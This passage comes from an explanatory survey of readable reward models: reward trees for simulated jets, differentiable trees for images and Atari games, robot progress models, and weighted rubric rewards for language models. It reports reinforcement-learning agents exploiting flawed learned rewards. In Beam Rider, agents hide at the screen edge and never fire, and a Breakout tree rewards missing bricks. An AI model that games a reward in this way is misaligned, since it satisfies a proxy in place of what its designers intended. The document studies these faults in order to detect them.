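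Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, found that rewards with more features were harder to understand and took more mental effort. Showing people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but complete information took more effort to process. Grouping related features reduced that effort when rewards were complex.

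Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, tested something closer to a reward tree. They divided a five-by-five grid into one to eight regions and showed people a coloured map of them. Bewley and Lecue similarly drew the leaves of their trees as coloured rectangles. The 51 participants then ranked features of the reward by importance and drew the path they thought would earn the most. Sanneman and colleagues excluded six of them for missing attention checks or giving incomplete answers.

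People did worse when the regions gave a less accurate picture of the true rewards. On two versions of the grid, the correlations between inaccuracy and performance were −0.83 and −0.97 for ranking, and −0.68 and −0.63 for drawing a path. More detailed maps took more effort on one version, with a correlation of 0.53. On the other, the correlation was 0.23, too weak to rule out chance. Pruning a reward tree involves a similar compromise between accuracy and effort.

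Sanneman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 47 people, using rewards that depended on colour. More accurate explanations again helped people rank features, but not choose a good path. Understanding a reward and predicting the behaviour it will produce are partly separate skills. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues found a similar split among 124 participants. Only those who saw both saliency maps and bars showing the parts of the reward understood the agent significantly better than people with no explanation. In some situations, the same group was the worst at predicting the agent's next action.

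## What a tree costs in performance: the aircraft experiments

A readable reward model is not worth using if agents trained on it perform much worse. In 2022, Bewley and colleagues measured the difference in performance by training agents to fly simulated jets, using reward trees for some and neural network reward models for others.

The researchers chose jets because pilots can recognise good handling but often can't explain what makes it good. A reward model that captured pilots' judgement could score a trainee's flights, and an agent trained on it could demonstrate manoeuvres. Two of the five researchers worked at Thales, an aerospace and defence company.

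### Three flying tasks

In each task, the agent controls one jet and a second jet gives it something to aim for. About once a second, the agent chooses how much to pitch, roll and yaw, and how much thrust to use.

- Follow: the other jet flies straight and level, in the opposite direction to the agent's at the start. The agent has to turn round and fly alongside it.
- Chase: the other jet moves erratically. The agent has to stay with it and keep it in sight without dropping below an altitude of 50 in the simulator's units.
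- Land: the agent approaches a runway from a random height, angle and sideways position. Here the second jet only marks the ideal landing position.

Follow and Chase last 20 steps, and Land lasts up to 25. An oracle compared the flights using a hand-written reward for each task. The one for Chase was:

$$r = -\left(|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{sight error} + 5 \times \text{roll} + 100 \times [\text{altitude} < 50]\right)$$

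The sight error is the angle between the direction the agent's jet points and the direction to the other jet. Roll is how far the agent's jet tilts to the side. The bracket equals 1 when the jet is too low and 0 otherwise, so one step below the limit carries the same penalty as being 100 units too far from the other jet.

The reward for Follow has three terms, for distance, closing speed and the difference in tilt between the two jets. The reward for Land has 15, including penalties for climbing, high g-force and touching the ground before the runway. Bewley and colleagues spent several hours writing these formulas and thought many others would have been equally reasonable.

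### How the agents learned

Each run used 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights, and the researchers repeated every combination of task and reward model ten times. They tested trees grown with each of the two criteria described earlier, one that counts mispredicted preferences and one that measures variation within leaves. The neural network had three layers of 256 units and received the same 30 features as the trees.

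The agent used a planning algorithm called PETS. At each step, it generated 20 possible sequences of ten actions, predicted where each would take the jet, and added up the rewards the reward model would give. It generated new sequences similar to the best five and repeated this ten times. Then it carried out the first action of the best plan and planned again. The predictions came from five neural networks that had learned how the jet moves from 100,000 steps of random flying.

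This saves time because the agent doesn't have to relearn how the jet flies whenever the reward model changes. On Follow, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm needed about 50,000 flights and nine hours to do as well as the planner did with 200 flights in an hour or less. A person labelling flights during training would have spent most of those nine hours waiting for the next batch.

### The oracle regret ratio

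Returns from different tasks are on different scales, so Bewley and colleagues converted them into an oracle regret ratio:

$$\text{regret ratio} = \frac{G_{\text{oracle}} - G_{\text{learned}}}{G_{\text{oracle}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $G$ is a typical return measured with the true reward. The agent plans with the true reward for $G_{\text{oracle}}$, plans with the learned reward for $G_{\text{learned}}$, and acts at random for $G_{\text{random}}$. If these returns are −400, −640 and −2,400, planning with the learned reward lowers the return by 240 points. The gap between the oracle and random returns is 2,000 points, so the ratio is 0.12. A ratio of 0 means the learned reward worked as well as the true one, and 1 means the agent did no better than random.

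The table shows the median of the ten runs, with the best run in brackets. Lower is better.

| Task | Neural network | Tree that counts errors | Tree that measures variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The networks had the best median on every task. Trees built by counting errors came second, losing between 4% and 12% of the difference between the true reward and random behaviour. Trees built by measuring variation had the worst median on every task, although on Land the best runs of the two kinds of tree were almost equal.

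The best Follow tree lost less than half as much performance as the median one, so growing several trees and keeping the best would be worthwhile. But researchers can use the regret ratio to identify the best tree only when they know the true reward. With human labels, someone would have to choose by watching the flights or reading the trees.

The number of preferences a tree predicts correctly would be a poor substitute for measuring how well the resulting agent flies. On Follow and Land, the trees built by counting errors mispredicted fewer of the oracle's preferences than the networks did, yet the agents trained with them flew worse.

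Bewley and colleagues also plotted 500 flights from the best run of each type. The agents with neural networks flew almost exactly like those with the true reward, and the agents with error-counting trees were close behind. On Follow, these agents made a single banked turn and straightened up. The agent with the variation tree sometimes failed to reach the other jet. On Chase, the agent with the error-counting tree broke the altitude limit in eight of the 500 flights. These violations reduced the average return only slightly, but they would be unacceptable if the limit protected a real pilot.

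### Doing better than the true reward

A negative ratio means that an agent with a learned reward earned more true reward than an agent that used the true reward directly. This is possible because the planner tries a limited number of plans and looks only ten steps ahead, so it can miss the best behaviour even when it uses the true reward.

Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped, giving the agent more useful hints along the way. The small penalty for thirst helped the simulated creature in the same way. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that human judgements have sometimes produced a reward that is easier to learn from than the true one. In the Chase experiments, a reward for closing the distance could help an agent that is too far away to reach the other jet within its ten-step plan.

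Chance could explain some of the smaller negative values, especially those from the best of ten runs. Chance is less likely to explain the network's result on Chase, where the median was also below zero.

### Does the gap shrink as the reward gets more complex?

The median network outperformed the median error-counting tree by 0.120 on Follow, 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land. The true reward becomes more complex in the same order. Bewley and colleagues suggested that the gap may narrow as the true reward becomes more complex and less linear, but said they would need further experiments to test this.

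A plausible reason is that the reward for Follow rises steadily as the jet gets closer, and a tree can only approximate a steady rise. The reward for Chase includes a sudden penalty at an altitude of 50, which a tree can match with one test. Land fits this explanation less well, because 11 of its 15 reward terms also change gradually.

The tasks differ in other ways, including how the other jet moves and when an episode ends. A better experiment would change only the oracle's reward. In their 2023 paper, Bewley and colleagues used the same three tasks and repeated the caution in their discussion of the results, but their conclusion presented the shrinking gap as a finding.

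### Hard flying with helpful features

These tasks are much harder than the small maze or the pendulum. The state is 37 numbers describing the positions, angles, speeds and accelerations of both jets, and the agent adjusts four controls at once. Agents using reward trees of about 20 leaves still flew competently, so reward trees can work when the agent's movements are complicated.

The reward models had an easier job than the agent, because the engineers' 30 features included everything that the true rewards used.

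The network received the same features as the tree, so the comparison measures how much worse a tree performs when someone has already chosen features that describe the task well. The experiments did not test the network's advantage when the input is raw readings or video.

The simulator was basic as well. It included gravity and air resistance, but Bewley and colleagues did not claim it was realistic. The flights also lasted only 20 to 25 steps, which leaves less room for the errors that come from spreading credit evenly over a long episode.

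### Fewer labels and wrong labels

The main experiments used an oracle that never made mistakes. Bewley and colleagues then made the data worse in four ways, with five runs for each setting:

- They reduced the number of comparisons while keeping 200 flights.
- They reduced the number of flights while keeping 1,000 comparisons.
- They made the oracle choose the worse flight some of the time.
- They made the oracle give less weight to the earlier steps of each flight, like a person who mostly remembers the ending.

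Performance did not fall much with a quarter of the data (250 comparisons or 50 flights), and it improved little above 1,000 comparisons or 200 flights. At the labelling speed in Bewley and Lecue's experiments, a person would take about 25 minutes to make 250 comparisons.

The oracle could be wrong about 20% of the time before performance dropped significantly on any task. Networks still performed better than trees in most of these tests, but the gap usually narrowed as the data got worse. Bewley and colleagues concluded that trees are at least as robust to poor data as networks, and perhaps slightly more so.

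However, the oracle in this test made its mistakes at random, following the Bradley-Terry model, so it was most often wrong about flights of nearly equal quality. Such mistakes do little harm and tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but the errors of a person who consistently overlooks something, such as excessive g-force, do not.

### Reading the Chase tree

Bewley and colleagues examined the best Chase tree in detail. It has 17 leaves and a regret ratio of −0.011. Because they had written the true reward, they could check each part of the tree against it.

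| True reward for Chase | What the tree contains |
|---|---|
| A large penalty below an altitude of 50 | A test at 50, with low reward below it |
| Highest reward at a distance of 20 | No distance test below 43.3 |
| Higher reward when the other jet is in sight | Higher reward for a smaller sight error |
| Higher reward for staying upright | Tests on roll that broadly agree |
| Nothing else | Tests on other features, such as closing speed |

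The most serious fault is that the tree's distance tests don't distinguish between 5, 20 and 40 units, so the agent gets no extra reward for keeping a safe distance. Bewley and colleagues thought the data might contain too few comparisons that depended on this difference, and suggested choosing pairs more actively to find such details. An engineer who knew the intended distance could spot the omission before the jet flew and ask for comparisons of flights at close range.

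The extra features are a sign of causal confusion, but they may have helped. The tree penalises the jet for moving away from its target, a feature the true reward does not include. This penalty could be one of the hints that pushed the regret ratio below zero. Deleting every feature missing from the true reward might therefore make the agent fly worse.

Across all the recorded steps, the tree's rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the true rewards, but some leaves were less reliable. One generally good leaf also contained several steps with very low true rewards. Bewley and colleagues thought another test, perhaps on altitude, would have separated these steps from the rest.

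The tree can also explain the score of a single flight. In one of the rare flights that broke the altitude limit, the reward rose gradually over the first 16 steps as the jet closed in on its target, then fell sharply when the jet dropped below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues turned this reward history into a short text listing the tests that applied at each stage. A trainee pilot could use it to see where a flight lost points.

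### Tracing a penalty to 49 comparisons

Suppose an engineer wants to know why the tree gives such a low reward below an altitude of 50. To answer this, Bewley and colleagues looked at the part of the tree near the top that tests only distance and altitude. They traced the penalty back in three stages:

1. The low-altitude region contains 30 steps from four of the 200 flights, whose scores determine its reward.
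2. The scores of the four flights come from the oracle's comparisons, and all four are low.
3. In 49 comparisons, one flight entered the low-altitude region and the other entered the neighbouring region above it. The oracle preferred the flight that stayed out of the low region every time.

In a few of these comparisons, the preferred flight had a low overall score but still beat one that had flown at too low an altitude. These pairs are more informative than the others, so an engineer could replay them first.

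The 49 comparisons do not completely determine the penalty, because the program fits all the scores together and comparisons between other flights also affect them. A preference for one whole flight over another does not prove that altitude was the reason. Here the true reward confirms that it was, but with human labels an engineer would have to watch the flights or ask the person who compared them.

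Tracing the penalty also shows that the tree's most important safety rule depends on only four flights. With a neural network, an engineer could search for flights below 50 and check their scores, but could not trace a reward back to the flights that produced it.

### Were real pilots ever involved?

These trees were not built from pilots' preferences. The 2023 paper, which reports the same experiments for an aviation audience, explains that collecting enough comparisons from pilots would have been costly and hard to organise. It leaves studies with real experts to future work and proposes growing a separate tree for each expert, so that people could compare the trees and see where the experts disagree.

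Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (January 2024), reports real human feedback only for the four earlier benchmark tasks. It treats the aircraft work separately and lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as future work. No later published study seems to have trained a reward tree on pilots' preferences.

In a related study, *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) recorded professional test pilots flying loops and rolls in a simulator at Turkish Aerospace. They then trained agents to follow the recordings, using a hand-written reward for matching the pilot's angles and speed and for moving the controls smoothly. Unlike learning from comparisons, this method needs a pilot who can fly the manoeuvre precisely, because the agent copies any flaws.

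A drone study suggests that human judgements may differ from an oracle's by much more than the trees' tests allowed for. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) wrote a reward function for flying repeated vertical loops. Its designer then compared 1,000 pairs of simulated flights. Excluding ties, the designer's choices agreed with the reward function only 60.7% of the time.

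This 39% disagreement is about twice the error rate that the trees tolerated, but it is a different kind of error. Merk and colleagues attribute it to qualities that people notice and the formula leaves out, such as smoothness and timing. They used the human comparisons to train a group of neural reward models, and the resulting policy flew the loops on a real drone without further training. The process took just under five hours, including the labelling. A tree might have done worse if its features did not capture smoothness or timing.

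People also miss things that an oracle can measure. Merk and colleagues point out that someone watching a flight can judge its path but not how much energy it uses, and that the camera angle affects what they see. The oracle for Land penalised g-force and engine thrust, neither of which is easy to see in a video. The replay will need to display both if pilots are to judge them.

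## Learning readable rewards from images

The trees in the aircraft experiments tested 30 features that engineers had prepared, but raw images don't come with such a list. In the Atari experiments described below, the reward model receives four 84-by-84-pixel frames of the game at a time, or 28,224 brightness values. A tree that tests one feature at a time would have to check whether one of these values is above a threshold, and the result would mean very little. If the ball moves two pixels to the left, different pixels light up, so the tree would need separate tests for every place the ball could be.

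Kalra and Brown instead use trees that test the whole image. They presented the method at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2024, and knew of no earlier readable tree that could learn rewards from images.

### Tests that give probabilities

A differentiable decision tree has the same shape as an ordinary one, but each test gives a probability of going left instead of a yes or no:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

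Here $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values, and $w$ contains one weight for each pixel. The weights act as a pattern to match. Bright pixels make the left branch more likely where the weights are positive and the right branch more likely where they are negative. The bias $b$ shifts the balance between the branches, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the probability changes with $w \cdot x + b$. If $w \cdot x + b$ is 0.5, the chance of going left is 62% when $\beta$ is 1 and 99% when it is 10.

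For Atari games, Kalra and Brown used a more powerful test that passes small filters over the image, as image-recognition networks do, and then weighs the results. In both versions, every test receives the original image rather than the output of the test above it, so a reader can trace each decision directly to the pixels.

They also tried two kinds of leaf:

- A class leaf chooses from a list of rewards that the designer supplies, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. It learns a probability for each reward on the list.
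- An interpolated leaf needs only the lowest and highest possible reward. It learns a point somewhere between them.

The reward for an image is an average over all the leaves:

$$r(x) = \sum_\ell P_\ell(x)\, v_\ell$$

$P_\ell(x)$ is the probability that the image reaches leaf $\ell$, found by multiplying the probabilities along the path, and $v_\ell$ is the leaf's reward. For a class leaf, $v_\ell$ is the average of the listed rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

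Suppose a tree has three tests and four leaves with rewards of 1, 2, 0 and 3. An image has a 90% chance of going left at the top and then an 80% chance of going left again, so it reaches the first leaf with probability 0.72 and the second with probability 0.18. If it goes right at the top, it is equally likely to go left or right at the next test, so it reaches each of the last two leaves with probability 0.05. The image's reward is 0.72 × 1 + 0.18 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.23.

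Adding these rewards over a trajectory gives its return, and the training loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A small change to any weight or leaf now changes the loss slightly, so gradient descent can adjust the whole tree at once. Bewley and Lecue needed four separate stages to grow their trees.

The reward of 1.23 comes from every leaf in the tree, so no single path explains it. Kalra and Brown therefore also tested a hard version, which follows only the most likely path. In the example, the hard reward is 1, and a reader can explain it with two decisions.

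### Silent misalignment in CartPole

The CartPole tree, which had a rule for the pole's angle but none for the cart's position, was of this type. It had three tests and four class leaves with possible rewards of 0 and 1, and Kalra and Brown trained it on 2,000 comparisons. Because the tree had only two inputs, they could draw each test as a coloured map of position against angle, and the colours changed mainly with the angle.

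They then measured how much the missing rule lowered performance. In the usual setting, the cart starts near the middle of the track. In a second setting, it starts between 2.35 and 2.45 units from the middle, around the limit of 2.4. Each entry in the table is the average true reward over ten training runs, out of a maximum of 200.

| Reward used in training | Usual start | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
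| Tree, soft | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

At the edge, the agents trained on learned rewards still balanced the pole but let the cart leave the permitted range. The network and the trees shared this fault because they learned from the same biased recordings. The network's lower score from the usual start is weak evidence for trees, because it came largely from three of the ten runs, in which the agent seems to have forgotten what it had learned.

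Kalra and Brown call this fault silent misalignment, by analogy with a silent bug in a program. The reward is wrong, but the agent behaves well in ordinary tests.

### Reading a tree of handwritten digits

CartPole has no images, so the next tasks used grids in which every square contains a picture of a handwritten digit. The true reward for being on a square is its digit. The agent can move in four directions, and the reward model has to learn from comparisons of paths which pictures have higher rewards. The small grid is 5 by 5 with digits from 0 to 3, and the large one is 10 by 10 with digits from 0 to 9. Kalra and Brown also ran a version with only 0 and 1.

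The table shows the agents' return as a percentage of the best possible return. The results for the two harder versions are averages over 100 grids.

| Reward model | Digits 0–1 | Digits 0–3 | Digits 0–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class leaves, soft | 92.4 | 71.7 | 79.6 |
| Class leaves, hard | 82.3 | 71.7 | 79.6 |
| Interpolated leaves, soft | 100.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| Interpolated leaves, hard | 100.0 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
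| Neural network | 98.2 | 99.5 | 97.7 |
| Random behaviour | 7.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

Interpolated leaves performed nearly as well as the network, though the hard version lost three to four percentage points on the harder grids. Class leaves did much worse. On the grid with digits 0 to 3, all three tests in the tree picked up nearly the same visual feature, and the leaves gave only rewards of 0 or 3. Class leaves also require the designer to list every possible reward in advance.

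To read a test, Kalra and Brown started with a blank image, switched on one pixel at a time and recorded how much the probability of going left changed. For the simple test, this is the same as plotting its weights. The tree for digits 0 to 3 was easy to follow. The top test sent 1s and 2s to the left and 0s and 3s to the right, using pixels low in the centre of the picture. The test on the left separated 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke of the 1, and the test on the right separated 0s from 3s by the left-hand curve of the 0 and the point in the middle of the 3. Each digit had its own leaf, with a reward close to the true one. Although the tree was trained on comparisons without digit labels, its pictures were about as clear as those from a tree trained on the correct label for every image.

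The tree for all ten digits has 15 tests and 16 leaves. Its top test roughly separates digits with straight strokes from digits with curves, but people write some digits both ways, so 2s, 3s, 5s and 8s appear on both sides. Kalra and Brown could see some trends further down but found it hard to say exactly how the tree sorted the images. The aircraft trees had a similar number of leaves but were much easier to read, because each test was a short statement about a named quantity.

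### Atari: weaker agents and useful warnings

The last experiments used the video games Breakout, where the player scores by bouncing a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships. The researchers compared the trees, which had three tests and four interpolated leaves, with T-REX, an existing neural reward model.

No images reached some of the leaves. In the Breakout tree, no image went right at either of the two lower tests, so only two of the four leaves were used. Kalra and Brown retrained the trees with a penalty for tests that split the images unevenly. The table shows the agents' true scores as interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the results.

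| Reward model | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft | 12.8 | 94.9 |
| Tree, hard | 16.6 | 64.1 |
| Tree with penalty, soft | 29.3 | 30.2 |
| Tree with penalty, hard | 15.0 | 7.6 |
| Neural network | 48.9 | 254.9 |

No tree consistently matched the network on either game. The best Breakout tree had a higher average, 83.5 against 58.3, but its results had a standard deviation of 131, so a few excellent results account for its lead. The network's advantage is partly due to its size, since it processes each image through four layers of filters, while each test in the tree has only one.

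The trees were more useful for finding faults. Drawing the effect of single pixels works poorly for Atari, so Kalra and Brown sorted game images by their probability of going left at each test and compared the two ends of the list. In Breakout, images at one end had many bricks missing and those at the other had few. The tree gave more reward when more bricks were missing, and the researchers found no sign that it detected the ball hitting a brick, which is what the game rewards. This is causal confusion, since missing bricks only accompany success. The fault is hard to see in the agent's play, because an agent rewarded for missing bricks will usually knock out bricks. But once most of the wall has gone, the agent could collect the reward at every step without hitting anything.

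In Beam Rider, the tree's top test separated shots that hit from shots that missed. The next test gave a reward of 1 when the agent was about to hit a ship and 0 when it had just hit one. The two sets of images differed by a yellow flash, which appears when an enemy is destroyed. Kalra and Brown found that the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, so the tree had apparently learned to give any yellow flash a low reward.

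This fault showed in the behavior of the trained agents, which moved to one end of the screen and stayed alive there without ever firing. Agents trained on the network's reward did the same, but nobody could have predicted this by inspecting the network. The problem was visible in the tree before any agent had trained, which is the study's strongest evidence for readable rewards in a visual task.

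Sorted images are harder to interpret than a rule such as "altitude below 50". The reader can see which images a test separates but has to guess what the images in each group have in common. In Breakout, any feature of the picture that changes with the number of bricks would produce the same order. A saliency map requires much the same guesswork.

### Soft rewards train better, hard rewards explain better

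Kalra and Brown describe their results as mixed, and the main reason is a conflict between the soft and hard rewards. A soft reward changes gradually as the picture changes, which gives the agent feedback along the way. A hard reward stays the same until the picture falls into a different leaf. The hard reward worked well on CartPole and the digit grids, so agents could train on exactly the reward that people had read. On each of the Atari games, a soft reward gave the best result.

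They suspect that hard rewards are too sparse for complex games, but the evidence is thin. Soft rewards did better in three of the four Atari comparisons in the table. The exception is the Breakout tree with only two working leaves, whose hard reward could take just two values. If sparseness were the whole explanation, the hard reward should have done worst relative to the soft one on that tree, though a difference as small as 12.8 against 16.6 could be due to chance.

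Sharpening the tests during training can bring the two versions closer. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) does this for trees that plan bridge maintenance. It starts with soft tests, gradually makes them more decisive, and then freezes them into yes-or-no tests. Freezing changes little because the tests are already close to yes or no by then. For a reward tree, this would make the reward that people read nearly the same as the one the agent learns from, but it would not help if agents need the gradual hints that soft tests provide.

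*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) deals with tree size by adding tests only where they are useful instead of filling every level. Given enough tests, these trees imitated a neural network more closely than full trees with the same number of tests did. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) tries to make the trees more readable.

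*ConceptTree* (2026) comes closest to solving the problem with pixels. A neural network turns a robot's observations into scores for named concepts, and an ordinary decision tree then tests one concept at a time. A person can change a concept's score and see at once how the decision would change. A reward tree built this way would again have tests that people can put into words, if the network scores each concept correctly.

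The bridge, heat pump and robot trees all choose actions. Kalra and Brown argue that a readable policy shows what triggers an action but not what the agent is trying to achieve, and that a reward can carry over to a robot with a different body. But no study since theirs seems to have trained a reward tree on images. Research on rewards for robots has mostly used other approaches.

### Reward models trained on robot videos

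Much recent work trains large models to estimate a robot's progress from video, so that the robot earns reward before it has finished its task. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) builds such a model on a four-billion-parameter vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text. Given a video and a written instruction, the model estimates for each frame how much of the task the robot has completed.

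The model learns partly from comparisons, but nobody had to label them. Liang and colleagues constructed them from more than a million existing recordings, which covered 21 types of robot as well as people:

- A successful attempt beats a failed attempt at the same task.
- A recording of the task in the instruction beats a recording of a different task.
- A video played forwards beats one that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

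The comparisons made a large difference. Liang and colleagues tested how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new scenes. A perfect ranking would score 1. A model trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts in them raised it to 0.64. The best earlier model scored 0.50.

On a real robot arm, the reward also raised a policy's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes of training, while a policy trained with a rival reward model, RoboReward, reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

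The readable part of this reward is its output, a progress curve that someone can compare with the video. In one example, the curve climbed as the robot carried a marker to a pen holder and fell sharply when the robot dropped it. But the curve shows only how the model scores an existing recording. Unlike the Beam Rider tree, it does not show what the model would reward in a situation that nobody has filmed.

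The training labels assume that progress rises at a steady rate from start to finish in each successful demonstration. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* criticises this common practice because real progress is uneven. A robot may spend a long time lining up a part and then finish in a second. The survey also warns that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, so the success rates above do not prove that the progress curves are accurate.

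### Preferences along named axes

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let human judges name the ways in which two videos of robots differ, such as speed or hygiene, and pick a winner for each. For example, one robot serving toast may pick it up with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. A judge asked only which video is better overall would have to decide which fault is worse.

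In the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of videos and gave 1,477 answers under 41 labels. Each answer took about half as long as an overall preference, because one viewing produced several answers. The labels also changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, people first judged whether it made each fold at all, and later judged wrinkles and alignment.

A single neural reward model learns from all the answers. It takes the name of an axis along with the video, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to each axis separately. The policy then learns which behaviour goes with which scores, so a user can ask for high scores on chosen axes without retraining the policy. In one simulated task, the demonstrations showed fast work on the left and slow work on the right, but the policy also managed to work fast on the right.

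On four tasks with a real robot arm, the method's success rate was 38 percentage points higher than that of the next best method. The advantage was less clear in a simulated task of sorting objects into containers. There the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary preferences with the same number of comparisons, and the margins of error overlap.

This reward is readable enough to be useful. If the robot puts plates down too hard, an engineer can check whether the carefulness score fell at that moment. In one table-setting example, the separate scores rose when the robot placed the matching item, while a reward trained on overall preferences jumped near the end for no visible reason. Engineers still can't see how the network judges carefulness, and it may respond to something that merely accompanies careful work.

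Asking people for their reasons, as in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, could reduce that risk. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tests directly for causal confusion in images. During training, one background colour always appears with the preferred video. The colours are reversed in the test, so a reward model that relies on the background will prefer the wrong videos. The same test would work on any reward model that takes images, including ones nobody can read.

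### Programs that track objects

Rewards written as code have the same difficulty with images as ordinary trees, because a program needs variables, such as the distance from a gripper to a handle, that a simulator can supply but a camera can't. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) obtains them with software that tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions. A person has to mark these items once for each type of task, which takes about a minute.

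The FLORA system learns from five demonstrations and uses no human comparisons. A language model writes candidate programs that turn the tracked motion into a progress score, and a separate search tunes the numbers in each program. The language model then revises the best candidates based on how they performed.

| Real robot task | Training time | FLORA | Best neural reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
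| Open a box | 20 minutes | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Insert a peg | 20 minutes | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 60 minutes | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Open a box, camera moved by about 45° | 30 minutes | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Open a different box | 30 minutes | 17 and 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The neural reward model caught up on the first two tasks after 40 minutes. (Xu and colleagues tried two different boxes, which is why the last row has two results for FLORA.)

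To test how much the program contributed, Xu and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that received the same tracked motion. The network followed the course of successful attempts slightly better but was much worse at ranking successes above failures, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with the program's 0.80. When the objects started in unfamiliar positions, the correlations were closer, at 0.52 for the network and 0.57 for the program. Xu and colleagues call the program's structure the decisive factor in coping with new conditions, but this small difference gives that claim little support. Tracking objects instead of pixels may matter more.

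FLORA uses the program only for potential shaping, on top of a separate success signal that defines the goal. The program is meant to guide the robot towards that goal, but it can guide it poorly. For example, if a peg jams, the robot has to pull it back before trying again, and the program penalises this because the progress score falls. The program is also only as reliable as its measurements, which come from tracking software made of neural networks, so nobody can check them by reading the code.

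Some tasks depend on the order of events, which a tree that scores one moment at a time cannot represent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists both Bewley and Lecue's tree and the reward machine as readable rewards. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages in which each event moves the task from one stage to another. The original version requires a hand-written function to detect these events. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) replaced this function with formulas that apply directly to the agent's observations, and matched the original's results.

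### Rewards that are only partly readable

Other projects combine a readable part with a neural network. *CLIFT* (2026) trains humanoid robots. A vision-language model follows written guidelines to score each frame of a video from 0, for a robot that has not started the task, to 100. The model produces several sets of scores, and CLIFT uses 100 human comparisons to choose which ones to keep. A neural reward model then learns to reproduce the chosen scores. People can read the guidelines, but the robot's rewards during training come from the neural network.

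*Residual Reward Models* starts with a reward that an engineer or a language model has written, and adds a correction that a neural network learns from comparisons:

$$r(s, a) = r_{\text{written}}(s, a) + r_{\text{correction}}(s, a)$$

The written part gives the robot a sensible direction from the start, so it needs fewer comparisons. The network can change the reward by at most one point either way, but the method also rescales the written part to a similar size, so the correction can outweigh it. The researchers found that the method still worked when they reversed the meaning of the written rewards. This helps training, but it means someone who has approved the written part may know little about the total reward. The correction is a single number at each step, so an engineer can plot it beside the written reward and first examine the moments where the two have opposite signs.

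## Readable rewards for language models

Ordinary decision trees have the same difficulty with text as with pixels, because a single word means little by itself. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, made each test in the tree a plain-language question that a language model answers, but their trees classify texts and do not reward an agent. In most readable rewards for language models, a neural network instead scores each response on named qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and a short rule combines the scores into one reward.

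### A readable rule over neural scores

The simplest rule is a weighted sum of a network's judgements. A linear reward for a car could have the same form, but with measurements such as speed instead of judgements. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses the weighted sum for rewards based on written criteria.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and a network rates two answers from 0 to 4:

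| Quality | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | 4 | 3 |
| Verbosity | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The long answer wins, although it is less correct and no more helpful. Its lead comes entirely from the weight on verbosity. If an engineer changes that weight from 0.2 to 0, the short answer wins by 2.7 to 2.4. At a weight of 0.1, the two answers tie.

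The engineer can read some layers of this reward but not others:

- The rule is fully readable. Three weights determine how the scores turn into a reward.
- The scores are visible, so the engineer can compare them with the response and disagree.
- The network that produces the scores is unreadable, so nobody can see how it arrives at a 3 for correctness.

A score may therefore measure something other than what its name suggests. If the network rates long answers as more helpful regardless of their content, the helpfulness score still favors length even when the verbosity weight is zero. Detecting this bias requires post hoc methods such as the one by He and colleagues.

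### Weights that change with the prompt

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, an early and influential model of this kind. They left the network of an ordinary eight-billion-parameter reward model unchanged and used eight datasets to train a new final layer that predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

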